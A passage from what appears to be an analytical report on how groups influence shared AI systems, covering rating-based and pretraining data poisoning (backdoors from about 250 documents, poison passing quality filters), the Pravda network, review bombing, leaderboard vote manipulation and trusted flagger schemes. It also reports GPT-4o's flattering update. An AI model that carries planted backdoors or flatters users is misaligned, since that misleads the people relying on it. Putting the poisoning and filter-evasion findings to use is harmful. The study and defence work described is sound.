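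The invented animal and the false news mostly failed on open-ended questions, which people ask an assistant far more often than multiple-choice ones. After training on sets of up to 5,000 ratings, the model went back to its old answers, even when 40% of the ratings were hostile. In a preliminary run with 5,000 hostile ratings out of 10,000, it gave planted answers 16% of the time. At a minute per exchange, one person would need a little over three hours to produce 200 ratings, but more than two working weeks to produce 5,000.

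Insecure code was the exception, probably because the model had already learned to write it and the ratings only had to make it do so more often. A coalition may therefore find it easier to get an assistant to do more of something it already does sometimes, such as recommending a well-known brand, than to get it to assert something new.

The results also depended on the training method. With another common method, the planted answer turned up in about 11% of multiple-choice questions and 5% of open-ended ones. These effects are far smaller, though Hillel and colleagues call them comparable. Both methods train the model directly on the ratings. Meta's system instead trained a reward model on users' heart reactions and used it to train the chatbot, so these results may not carry over to it.

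Someone with privileged access to the training data was much more effective at teaching the model a falsehood than an ordinary user. When Hillel and colleagues wrote 200 hostile examples directly into the data, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended ones. An ordinary user can rate only what the model itself has written, which seems to protect the model considerably.

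### Why 250 documents can be enough

Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Developers once had reason to think this volume protected them, because earlier experiments assumed that an attacker needed to supply a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an enormous amount of writing.

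Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found otherwise. They had privileged access to the training data and put harmful documents straight into it. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents each. They aimed to create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. In this case, the intended behavior was producing gibberish.

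Adding 250 documents worked at every model size, but 100 were too few. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text. The pattern held in fine-tuning, when developers adapt a trained model with a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an open model from Meta's Llama family to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of harmful examples, even as the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The result was the same for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service.

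The finding that a group needs a fixed number of documents is consistent with a model in which it needs a share of the data. When a trigger phrase never occurs in ordinary text, ξ is zero and so is the critical mass, which means no amount of clean data can cancel the group's effect. The group then only needs to supply enough examples for the model to learn the pattern. Hardt and colleagues left out that requirement by assuming a firm that knows the distribution of its data perfectly.

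The fixed number probably does not apply to subjects that other people also write about. If 5% of ordinary ratings concern medical advice, a pool of one million ratings contains 50,000 of them and a pool of ten million contains 500,000, so a coalition that wanted to change the model's medical advice would have to grow with the pool. A newly invented phrase is different because a pool of any size contains no ordinary ratings about it.

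In later experiments, reported in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), a model's sensitivity to planted text depended on its size and on how far training had progressed. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one kind of backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and other behaviors may need more or fewer.

Most coalitions also want something other than a backdoor. A firm that wants an assistant to recommend its brand needs it to do so when people ask ordinary questions about appliances, not when they type a secret phrase. The training data already contains many other documents that shape the answers to those questions, so the firm is back in the rows of the table that require more data. The document count is the strongest evidence that one person can affect a shared model, but it is weak evidence that one person can change the model's defaults.

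### Getting past the filters

Outsiders can't place documents directly in a developer's training data. They have to publish them where a crawler will collect them, and the documents then have to pass the developer's filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) treats these as separate hurdles and notes that filters may remove harmful text before training.

But common filters look for low-quality text rather than false text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested them on material from Poison Fountain, a campaign to spoil AI training data. A widely used quality classifier rated 42.6% of the campaign's text as good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. The campaign's text was more fluent than much of the real web. For three published sets of harmful training data, the share that survived filtering was always within 6.4 percentage points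 of the share for clean versions of the same material. These filters would give little protection against a competent organizer, though developers may use other filters they have not disclosed.

Removing sources by name works better once somebody has identified them. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers excluded websites under European Union sanctions and other sources of Russian state propaganda, and believed they were the first to do so when training a language model. This method would not catch an association whose members publish under their own names on respectable sites.

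Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic versions of the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, and the rate varied with how the harmful examples had been mixed into the training data. Earlier studies disagree about how well backdoors persist.

Most of the models in these experiments were also small, probably far smaller than today's commercial assistants. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, so size does not obviously protect the assistants. But the figures of 125 résumés, 200 ratings and 250 documents all come from the smaller models. They are evidence about how influence grows with numbers rather than estimates of how much data it would take to change ChatGPT or Claude.

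### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to influence commercial chatbots through published text is probably Russian. In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a group of coordinated websites, now usually called the Pravda network, that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* cites estimates of more than 190 sites and 3.6 million articles in 2024, or almost 10,000 a day. Few people seem to read the sites, and researchers who followed the network concluded that its main purpose was to flood the training data of language models, a tactic they named "LLM grooming."

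To test whether this worked, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, about 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time, according to the audit, which NewsGuard published in March 2025 and the AI Incident Database reproduces. NewsGuard saw the result as confirming a promise by John Mark Dougan, who ran a separate network of Russian propaganda sites, that such material could "change worldwide AI."

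In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. They too gave chatbots prompts based on Kremlin-linked claims, in a small, preliminary audit. They attributed the references to Russian disinformation to data voids, not manipulation. A data void is a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a chatbot searching for an answer finds mostly unreliable sources.

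Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. NewsGuard asked about claims the network itself had been pushing, where its articles face the least competition from other sources. The 33% failure rate therefore applies to those claims, and we can infer very little from it about ordinary questions on Russia or Ukraine.

Failure rates also depend on how refusals are scored. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) gives a failure rate of 24% on the network's claims, but counts refusals to answer as failures. The company's audit of Dougan's network counted them as no misinformation. According to figures quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, chatbots in that audit repeated false claims in 181 of 570 answers, or 32%, and refused to answer another 144 times. Counting those refusals as failures would have raised the rate to 57%.

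More fundamentally, both audits had to infer the cause of the chatbots' answers. A chatbot may repeat a claim because it learned the claim in training, because it found one of the network's articles through a live search, or because other sites had published the same thing. Outside auditors can't retrain a commercial chatbot without the network's articles to see what changes. The cause matters to the developer, who can quickly block a website from search results but may have to retrain a model to remove what it has learned.

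The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In a later article, *AI and Data Voids* (2025), McKenzie Sadeghi, who worked on NewsGuard's audit, also emphasizes data voids, describing propaganda as exploiting gaps in online information. On that view, the network is a group taking advantage of such a gap. Alyukov and colleagues are right that a chatbot can pick up a falsehood without anyone having targeted it, and the audits don't show that the millions of articles achieved more than a few hundred would have. A data void is a subject with a very small ξ, where the critical mass model predicts that a little coordinated text has a large effect.

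Even if the Pravda network changed chatbots' answers, it is an awkward example of collective action. Its operators coordinated thousands of articles a day without having to persuade thousands of people to write them, and a state-sponsored operation does not have a free-rider problem.

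## Review bombing and coordinated rating campaigns

Outsiders can rarely tell whether planted text or coordinated ratings changed a chatbot. The effects of similar efforts are easier to see on online stores and review sites, where scores are public. Review bombing is a burst of coordinated ratings meant to punish or reward, often for reasons other than the quality of the thing rated. It usually starts when an event angers people and someone calls for action. The ratings then move a public score, the platform decides whether to step in, and the target decides whether to give in.

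### Helldivers 2: a campaign that won

In early May 2024, Sony announced that people who played the cooperative shooting game Helldivers 2 through the PC game store Steam would soon need a PlayStation Network account. Players in about 177 countries could not open one, according to PC Gamer. A community manager for the game suggested that players show their displeasure in reviews, and was nearly fired for it.

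*Helldivers 2 Steam reviews see a huge positive turn*, from Video Games Chronicle, reports that the game received more than 100,000 negative reviews in under 48 hours. The share of negative reviews was 95% on Friday, 96% on Saturday and 98% on Sunday, and Sony dropped the account requirement on Monday. Game World Observer (2024) puts the three-day total at over 330,000 negative reviews, though other outlets reported 200,000 or 300,000. American players also joined in, even though they could easily open an account, so self-interest doesn't explain the turnout.

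These players were used to acting together because the game regularly sets its whole community a shared objective, called a Major Order. After Sony gave in, moderators posted a mock order named "Operation Clean Up", which asked players to replace their negative reviews with positive ones, as Inverse describes. More than 200,000 positive reviews followed within a couple of days, according to Push Square's *Helldivers 2 User Reviews* (2024). Olson's by-product theory fits this case well, since the players had already gathered for the game and learned to follow its instructions, so the campaign took almost no effort to organize.

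The reviews were probably not Sony's only reason for retreating, since Steam had stopped selling the game in more than 150 countries. But the players wanted Sony to reverse one specific decision, which it could do in a day. A 2017 campaign against Grand Theft Auto V had the same advantage. Players review-bombed the game after the publisher's lawyers shut down a modding tool, and the publisher later changed its mind, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Steam now fighting review bombs with diagrams*.

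### TikTok in India: a campaign that Google erased

TikTok's Indian critics had several grievances but no single demand. In May 2020 the YouTube star CarryMinati mocked TikTok's creators in a video. Others were angry about a TikTok clip by Faizal Siddiqui that they said glorified acid attacks on women, and some reviewers blamed China, where TikTok's owner is based, for COVID-19. People spread the call to act with hashtags such as #IndiansAgainstTikTok, NDTV reported, and the app's average rating on Google's Play Store fell to 1.2 stars.

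Google concluded that critics had set up fake accounts to amplify the protest, according to The Business Standard's *Google deletes millions of negative TikTok reviews from Playstore*, which relies on the BBC. After a first round of deletions, TikTok's average rating was still below two stars. Android Police (2020) reported that by May 28 Google had removed more than eight million reviews and the average was back at 4.4. Google described the deletions as a measure against spam. It is unclear how many of the deleted reviews came from fake accounts and how many from real people who disliked TikTok.

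Apple apparently deleted nothing. By NDTV's figures, TikTok's average in Apple's store fell from 4.5 stars to 3.5 and then to 3.4, while the number of ratings grew from 1.1 million to 1.2 million in a week. At the end of the month, the app had 3.4 stars there and 4.4 in the other store in the same country. The other store's score was higher, despite the larger protest there, because its owner had removed the protest ratings.

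The critics got an apology from Siddiqui, and TikTok deleted copies of the clip. India's government banned the app a month later, but it cited national security and acted after a deadly border clash with China.

### What a burst looks like in the data

Ordinary reviews on Steam are mostly favorable. *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026) compares reviews from before and after late 2019, when Steam began prompting players to write them. About 81% of 7.6 million earlier reviews were positive, compared with 91% of 9.2 million later ones. The number of reviews per month nearly tripled, though the later period includes the first year of the pandemic, when many people played more. A day on which 98% of reviews are negative stands out against either baseline. The ten-point rise also suggests that a platform may be able to change a score considerably by changing who writes reviews.

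A burst moves some scores much more easily than others. If a game has n reviews, a share q of them positive, then b negative reviews bring the positive share down to

$$\frac{qn}{n+b}$$

Consider a game with 50,000 reviews, 81% of them positive. Lowering its score to 40%, the point below which Steam is less likely to feature a game, takes about another 51,000 negative reviews. But Steam also displays a separate score for the past 30 days. If 1,000 of the reviews are from that period, about another 1,000 negative ones will lower the recent score to 40%. An organizer can produce this visible result with about a fiftieth of the people needed to lower the overall score.

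*A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2024) examines how review-bombing reviews differ from ordinary negative ones. It uses English-language reviews from Metacritic, a site that publishes critics' and users' scores side by side, and treats a game as a likely target if users scored it at least four points out of ten below the critics. The 68 games that met this test averaged 777 reviews each, compared with 80 for the other 5,152 games. Some of that difference arises because the targets are mostly big releases, which attract more reviews anyway.

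He then trained a program to recognize bombing from a review's text alone. It classified 88% of reviews correctly, but it missed 27% of the bombing reviews and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. Those error rates would be a problem in everyday use, when bombing is rare. Among 10,000 reviews of which 500 are bombing, the program would correctly flag 365 and wrongly flag 380, so more than half of the flagged reviews would not be bombing. The labels are also debatable, because they count any score of 0 or 1 for one of the 68 games as bombing, even if it came from a buyer who sincerely hated a game that critics loved.

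*Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings* (Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo, 2021) is the most detailed study of a single case. In June 2020, people who objected to the politics they saw in The Last of Us Part II, a horror game with two female leads and a same-sex romance, flooded its Metacritic page with low scores. Of the 51,120 English reviews in the study, about 70% gave a 0, a 1 or a 10, and 79% came from accounts that had never reviewed anything else. Fewer than 4% looked fake. The true share was probably higher, because Metacritic may already have deleted some fakes and skillful ones are hard to spot.

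Most of the low scores came in the first four to six days. A slower wave of high scores followed, from people who wanted to cancel them out. Some of these reviewers admitted that the game did not deserve a 10 but gave it one anyway, strategically misreporting their opinions to counter a score they considered unfair. The average started below 5 and settled at 5.7, compared with a typical 7 for the site.

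The two camps behaved so similarly that a filter against one would also have removed reviews from the other. Ignoring first-time reviewers would have discarded four-fifths of the reviews and lowered the game's score, because newcomers gave it an average of 5.2 and experienced reviewers gave it 4.6.

### What each countermeasure gets wrong

Valve, the company that runs Steam, began in 2017 by adding a graph of each game's reviews over time so that shoppers could see sudden bursts. It had considered abolishing the review score but thought players would still want a summary. It also rejected a temporary lock on reviews because it was confident that the score would fall anyway once the lock ended, according to GameSpot's *Valve Is Addressing Steam's "Review-Bombing" Problem, Here's How*. The graph doesn't remove reviews or stop anyone from posting them, but it relies on shoppers to look at it.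 PC Gamer warned that it might even encourage bombing, and the graph does give campaigners a visible result in the form of a permanent spike on the product's page.

Valve's data showed that scores usually recovered after a bombing, but not when players were complaining about a real fault in the game, because new buyers ran into the same fault and reported it too, according to Neowin's *Histograms added to Steam's user review system to combat review bombing*. This gave Valve some reason to wait, since waiting separates many lasting problems from passing anger, though the score is misleading in the meantime.

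In 2019 Valve went further and began removing what it calls off-topic review bombs from Steam scores. According to the company's explanation, reprinted in Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores*, software flags unusual review activity and employees investigate the cause. If they judge the complaint off topic, they exclude every review from the affected period, including honest reviews about other matters, because Valve cannot read them all. The reviews stay visible, and shoppers can choose to count them again. Valve first did this in April 2019, when it excluded more than 4,000 reviews of Borderlands 2. Chee's (2019) *Steam Counteracts Review Bombs With Off-Topic Reviews Label* reported that players were angry that the game's sequel would at first be sold only through a rival store.

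Requiring proof of purchase works against fake accounts by making them expensive. A Steam score counts only reviewers who bought the game on Steam and played it, so 10,000 fake reviewers of a $40 game would cost $400,000, compared with $4,900 at the broadband industry's price of 49 cents per fake comment. The rule also excludes honest reviewers who got the game elsewhere or played a shared copy. In the sample used by *Ask More, Hear Less*, between a fifth and a quarter of reviewers had not bought the game on Steam. The rule does not stop real customers from organizing, as they did over Helldivers 2.

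Delaying reviews is an even weaker defense. Metacritic makes users wait 48 hours after a game's release before they can review it, but an angry person can easily wait two days, and the wave of negative reviews of The Last of Us Part II lasted longer than that. The delay also leaves early buyers without user reviews to warn them about a game that barely works at launch, such as Cyberpunk 2077 in 2020.

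Since August 2025, Steam has shown shoppers a score based on reviews in their own language. According to PC Gamer, Valve said it made the change because players in different regions can have very different experiences of the same game. The change also keeps some review bombing from affecting scores in other languages. Players, most of them Chinese, had review-bombed Baldur's Gate 3 because the head of its studio announced an award that their favorite, Black Myth: Wukong, did not win. PCGamesN's *Valve changes how Steam's user reviews work, seemingly to counter review bombing* points out that bombers could respond by writing in English.

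All these measures can also miss manipulation. In August 2026 the app developer Jeff Johnson complained that Apple was failing to detect "obvious" ratings fraud in its App Store (Lovejoy, 2026, *'Obvious' App Store ratings fraud going undetected by Apple, says StopTheMadness developer*).

Cantone and colleagues propose a jury system in which experienced users volunteer to judge other people's reviews. The platform would choose which reviews each volunteer saw, and the volunteers' verdicts would set each review's weight. A faction could still volunteer in large numbers, but it could not concentrate its members on one product's reviews.

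### Who decides that a complaint is off topic

Valve treats a complaint as on topic if it bears on how happy future buyers will be with the game. After long debates, the company ruled complaints about copy protection and license agreement changes off topic, reasoning that the general player cares less about them. This standard favors the majority's concerns over those of the people collective action theory expects to organize, a minority who care a great deal about something most users ignore.

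Valve's *User Reviews*, its guide for developers, calls complaints about business practices "valid feedback". Valve can still leave such complaints out of a game's score, but only because it excludes reviews by time period. If one player objects to a license change in a quiet month, the review affects the score, but if 5,000 players make the same objection in one weekend, their reviews may not. A weekend burst can come from people who all read the same news and never spoke to one another. Valve's software detects the burst, and employees then have to infer its cause.

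Valve's decisions are hard to predict. Sony's account requirement closely resembles a change in license terms, but the Helldivers 2 reviews evidently stayed in the score, which fell and then recovered as players revised them. Valve could reasonably have decided that a rule shutting out whole countries matters to future buyers. Surges of praise are also hard to classify. After the Notre-Dame fire in 2019, Ubisoft gave away Assassin's Creed Unity, and the game received many grateful reviews. In its post in RPG Codex's *Positive "Review Bombs"*, Valve acknowledges that its definition covered only attempts to lower a score.

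Valve also has its own interests. It earns a share of each sale, and in 2017 players bombed Dota 2, which Valve makes. An AI developer's position is more awkward because every complaint it judged would be about its own product. It would also have trouble applying Valve's off-topic test. Valve can separate, if imperfectly, what happens in a game from what its publisher does elsewhere. But people ask a general assistant about nearly everything, so a developer could hardly call the beekeepers' ratings on pesticides off topic. Any objection would have to be about how the ratings were organized or whether they were honest.

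### One-star reviews for ChatGPT

ChatGPT received a wave of one-star reviews after OpenAI announced an agreement on Friday, February 27, 2026, to supply it to the US military for classified work, in effect replacing Anthropic's Claude. One-star reviews in Apple's store rose 775% on Saturday and a further 100% on Sunday, according to Sensor Tower (2026), an app analytics firm. Sunday's total was about 17 times Friday's, though it is hard to infer from percentages how many people took part. Claude became the most popular iPhone app that Saturday, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

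OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then wrote that the company should not have rushed the deal and said it would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* also reports that downloads fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday. Losing users probably worried OpenAI more than the low ratings did, so the reviews only partly explain its response.

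Users left these reviews to protest a contract. The reviews may have helped change what the company promised, but they contained no information about which answers users prefer, so a reward model could learn nothing from them. For shared AI, app-store reviews are a form of public pressure, while the ratings that can enter training are given inside the product, where shoppers don't see them.

### Flattery without an organizer

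The best-documented case of those ratings harming a shared model, OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, did not involve a campaign. According to OpenAI's published account, the update did well on the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured flattery specifically. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

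OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on a Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the flattery until it could restore the old version. In its post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Users who press thumbs-up when an assistant agrees with them are rating honestly and independently, but their shared preference for agreement skews the ratings in one direction, as a coordinated campaign would. Suppose people choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. A million comparisons would then produce a margin of about 100,000 in favor of flattery. If opinion were evenly split, a coalition would need to add 100,000 ratings to produce the same margin.

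Tools designed to detect review bombing would not have flagged these ratings, which came from real users over an ordinary period and concerned the answers themselves. Choosing participants at random would not have removed the bias either, because a random sample of users who like flattery would share that preference. One of OpenAI's remedies, an opt-in early testing phase, could add its own bias, because the keenest users, such as those who later joined the #Keep4o campaign, are the most likely to volunteer. The company's more promising remedies were to test for flattery directly and to allow concerns about a model's behavior to block a release even when users like the model.

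Nobody manipulated GPT-4o under the definitions used for the beekeepers, so the case is only partly evidence against the conclusion that coalitions are the main source of manipulation.

### Votes in public model rankings

Public rankings of AI models display a score, which developers have a strong motive to manipulate because a good position brings them publicity, investors and customers. LMArena, the best-known ranking site, has users vote between two unnamed models, as does the French government's arena. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used about 100,000 past votes on 55 models to calculate how adding strategic votes would have changed the ranking.

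Fewer than 2,000 votes, under 2% of the total, could raise many models by two or three places. With about 10,000 votes, or 10%, one model rose 20 places, 23 models rose more than ten, and eight could reach the top five. A simpler voting strategy raised models by at most 15 places but got 15 models into the top five. Models with many rivals just above them were the easiest to raise.

The ranking uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as reward models, so it shares a weakness with the Borda count: a model's position depends partly on how voters rank other models against each other. For example, suppose 100 voters rank three models, and each first place earns two points and each second place earns one. If 51 voters prefer B to A to C, and 49 prefer A to B to C, then B wins by 151 points to 149. If three of A's supporters falsely rank C above B, B loses three points and A wins by 149 to 148, although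 a majority prefers B to A and nobody really thinks C is better than B. The equivalent on a ranking site is a false vote for C over B in a comparison that does not include A.

Fleisig and colleagues also tested two methods that need no false votes:

| Method | What the manipulator does | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | Votes for the worse answer when that helps the favored model | 20 places |
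| Strategic prompting | Asks about subjects on which the favored model does well, and votes honestly | 15 places |
| Strategic nomination | Enters copies of another model that the favored one beats more easily than its rivals do | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting together | Combines the last two | 45 places |

With strategic prompting, votes in Croatian raised one small model from 38th place to 23rd, and as few as 500 added prompts could change some models' ranks. Croatian speakers who often used the site in their own language would have the same effect without intending it. The site's operators would have to decide whether such voters were manipulating the ranking or just using the site.

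Fleisig and colleagues calculated these results from old data because they chose, for ethical reasons, not to interfere with a live ranking. Strategic voting also requires recognizing unnamed models, which the main results assume the manipulator can do. The number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total, so on LMArena's text ranking, which has more than five million votes, 2% would be more than 100,000 votes. The site's coding and search rankings are much closer in size to the study's data.

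Changing the formula helps somewhat. A version that gives extra weight to wins by strong models cut the largest rise caused by nomination from 15 places to eight, but slightly increased the average rise. Other ways of combining ratings might resist manipulation better. Sites could also give each subject equal weight or require voters to log in.

The most likely manipulator here is a company that wants its own model to rank higher. It gains enough from a higher ranking to pay for the votes itself, so it needs no volunteers. In Olson's terms, the company is a privileged group of one, and the ordinary users misled by the distorted ranking are a latent group. The effect on shared AI is mostly indirect. A ranking influences which model people choose and may influence which version a developer releases, but the votes change a model's behavior only if someone trains on them.

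### Why ratings inside an assistant are different

After the call to act, every stage of a review bombing depends on a public score. Helldivers 2 players watched the number of negative reviews climb all weekend, which gave them a reason to continue, and Sony and the press could watch it too. A coalition that gives low ratings to an AI assistant's answers has no public score to watch and can't tell whether the developer filtered its ratings out. Private ratings are therefore a poor way to protest, and will probably appeal mainly to groups that care more about the result than about being heard.

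Secrecy can protect such groups from rival campaigns. People defended The Last of Us Part II because they could see the attack on it. Pesticide makers couldn't see 2,000 beekeepers pressing thumbs-down, so they might never start a rival campaign. Only the developer could notice, and outsiders couldn't check whether it had overreacted, whereas TikTok's critics could check for overreaction when eight million reviews disappeared.

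Timing also works differently when ratings are collected for training. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 ratings a day for six months before training. A burst of 30,000 over one weekend would be less than 2% of the pool, and its timing would make it easy to find. But if only 1,000 of the other ratings concerned the same subject, the burst would outnumber them 30 to one unless somebody filtered it out. A group could also spread the same 30,000 ratings over the six months, at 167 a day, which would be hard to notice. Review bombers have rarely had to sustain a campaign for that long, because surges on Steam usually die down within days.

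Mistaken rating campaigns are also harder to undo once a model has learned from them. Valve can restore a game's score by excluding reviews from a certain period, and Helldivers 2 players revised their own reviews once Sony gave in. People who regret rating a model cannot take their ratings back after it has been trained on them, so the developer has to return to an older version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or train the model again.

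## Trusted flaggers and stakeholder councils

A group that an AI developer already consults has little need for a rating campaign. Invited channels give named people or organizations direct access to the developer, and these members need credentials or standing rather than many supporters. Somebody has to decide who qualifies, how quickly the company must respond and when a member loses its place. AI developers mostly settle this case by case, but European law now regulates one kind of invited channel on social media, the one for trusted flaggers. A trusted flagger is an organization whose reports of harmful or illegal content a platform handles with priority.

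### Article 22, from application to revocation

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online services handle illegal content. In the official text from the Council of the EU, Article 22 applies to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces. It therefore does not give anyone priority in reporting what an AI assistant tells a user in private, but it offers an example of an invited channel with written rules.

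Organizations, but not individuals, can apply for trusted flagger status to the Digital Services Coordinator, their country's regulator for the Digital Services Act. An applicant must show that it has expertise in finding a particular kind of illegal content, is independent of every online platform, and reports diligently, accurately and objectively.

In its *Article 22 Trusted Flaggers Guidance Document* (2024), Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, asks applicants for trusted flagger status to supply their founding documents, audited accounts, agreements with funders, conflict-of-interest rules, written procedures for flagging, and a sworn statement that no funder has attached conditions that would affect their impartiality. It aims to decide within three to four months of receiving a complete file.

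Once a coordinator approves an organization, platforms throughout the EU must give priority to its notices within its area of expertise and decide on them "without undue delay." Small companies are mostly exempt. The platform still judges whether the content is illegal and may reject the notice.

Giving trusted flaggers priority changes the order in which staff read notices, and it barely delays other notices as long as few have priority. Suppose reviewers get through 1,000 notices a day and have 10,000 waiting. A new ordinary notice waits ten days, and still about ten if trusted flaggers send one notice a day. If they sent 500 a day, it would wait 20 days.

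Each flagger must publish a report at least once a year that counts its notices by platform, by type of content and by what the platform did about them. If a platform has evidence that a flagger has submitted many imprecise, inaccurate or poorly supported notices, it must send that evidence to the coordinator. If the coordinator sees good reason to investigate, it suspends the flagger's status during the investigation. It can revoke the status afterward, but it must first let the flagger respond. The platform cannot revoke the status itself, so a company cannot get rid of a critic this way.

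### Who the trusted flaggers are

Coordinators in 22 countries had approved 90 trusted flaggers by November 6, 2026, up from 46 about a year earlier, according to *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026). Most are private organizations that protect children, oppose discrimination, check facts, represent consumers or fight piracy. Those that fight piracy are copyright holders or hired firms. The few public flaggers include financial supervisors that report scams.

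The European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists each flagger's areas of expertise. In April 2026 it named 71 organizations. Of these, 23 covered intellectual property and a different 23 covered the protection of minors, together almost two-thirds of the list.

Collective action theory easily explains how copyright holders organize. Film studios and record labels lose enough to piracy to make an enforcement body worth paying for, and a few large companies can fund one together. Children at risk of abuse can hardly organize themselves, and their representatives are mostly charities. This fits Walker's finding that patrons often pay to start groups that the beneficiaries could not have started themselves.

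The list also includes CropLife Lietuva, the Lithuanian branch of the pesticide industry association, as a flagger of illegal products. It should be good at recognizing counterfeit pesticides. But if an AI developer copied this system and gave such an association priority on everything to do with pesticides, beekeepers would want a place on the list too.

Consumer organizations are scarce. Euroconsumers (2026), a group of such organizations, complained to the Commission that they were only marginally represented, even though they handle complaints about scams and unsafe products every day. Euroconsumers has an interest in saying so, but Olson would have predicted this pattern, because the losses are spread thinly over many shoppers.

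### How much they report and how often platforms act

Trusted flaggers send about 0.1% of the notices that very large platforms receive, according to a Commission estimate that Euroconsumers cites. The Commission still considers these notices particularly important because of their quality and reliability.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared two sources on the second half of 2025. One was the reports that eight platforms published, and the other was an EU database to which the same platforms must send a record of each moderation decision. The two should agree, but they often do not:

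| Platform | Actions after trusted flaggers' notices, from its report | The same, from the EU database | Actions after other people's notices, from its report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,116 | 809 | 155,213 |
| X | 922 | None listed | 388,095 |
| Instagram | 476 | 208 | 89,275 |
| Snapchat | 407 | 390 | 2,961 |
| Pinterest | 362 | None listed | 1,362 |
| TikTok | 120 | 163 | 95,993 |
| YouTube | 84 | 1 | 418,761 |
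| LinkedIn | None listed | None listed | 484 |

The platforms reported that trusted flaggers' notices led to about 3,500 actions in six months, while other notices led to 1.15 million. The platforms also took nearly 800 million actions on their own initiative for breaches of their rules. The database contains fewer than half of the reported actions from trusted flaggers' notices. The two sources can differ even more on other notices. Snapchat recorded 1.76 million actions after such notices in the database but fewer than 3,000 in its report.

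These counts of actions do not show how often platforms agree with a trusted flagger. Trusted flaggers supplied about 0.1% of notices and prompted 0.3% of the actions that followed notices. These percentages are weak evidence that platforms act on trusted flaggers' notices three times as often as on others, because the first figure covers more platforms than the second and one notice can lead to several actions. The annual reports contain the numbers needed to measure agreement for each flagger. The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and human rights groups, has asked platforms to publish the proportion of trusted flaggers' notices that they accept and reject.

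Trusted flaggers report mixed results. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, interviewed representatives of seven flaggers and concluded that the status made platforms act faster and more often. One organization, which reports counterfeits and similar infringements, described a very high success rate and attributed it to the subject being more "black and white" than political content. Another said it had reported content it was sure was illegal, and the platform thanked it, then replied that the content did not violate its terms of service. One interviewee had made dozens of reports and thought fewer than ten appeared in the database.

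The interviews are modest evidence, since they cover about 15% of the flaggers approved at the time and no platforms. The flaggers also described obstacles that priority did not remove. Meta accepted only 20 web addresses per report, so one flagger had to split large reports into batches. Another platform gave a flagger a link that expired after an hour and accepted only ten addresses at a time.

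### YouTube's program and police referrals

Platforms had invited selected users and organizations to report content long before the law required it. YouTube's scheme originally relied on enthusiasts. In 2014 it had about 200 "super flaggers". A source told *The Wall Street Journal* that the vast majority were individuals who spent a lot of time reporting videos and fewer than ten were government agencies or nongovernmental organizations (NGOs), according to the Daily Dot.

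Some individual flaggers later told Tubefilter (2022) that Google had said it was shifting the program toward agencies and organizations, although a YouTube spokesperson said individuals were still welcome. One flagger, known as LightCode Gaming, said that reports had begun taking months to review. He or she also pointed out that 200 NGOs in the program had reported 157,437 videos from 2018 to 2021, or nearly 800 each, while 70 government agencies had reported 700, or ten each. Agencies may have used other routes, such as legal requests, so the low figure does not show that they had little influence.

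The scheme is now open only to organizations. Google's *About the YouTube Priority Flagger program* lists government agencies and NGOs as eligible if they have expertise in at least one policy area and report often and accurately. Members also get occasional training and regular discussions with YouTube about its policies. These discussions may be more useful to members than having their reports prioritized, because members can use them to argue about the rules themselves rather than individual videos. Google says its moderators judge members' reports by the same standards as anyone else's.

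Google chooses its own priority flaggers, while regulators choose the trusted flaggers under the DSA. DSA flaggers report material they believe is illegal, and priority flaggers report violations of Google's policies, which prohibit much that is legal. Many other schemes resemble Google's. *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) describes a Commission study that found 47 voluntary schemes, 31 of them run by platforms, and found that reputation often determined who got in.

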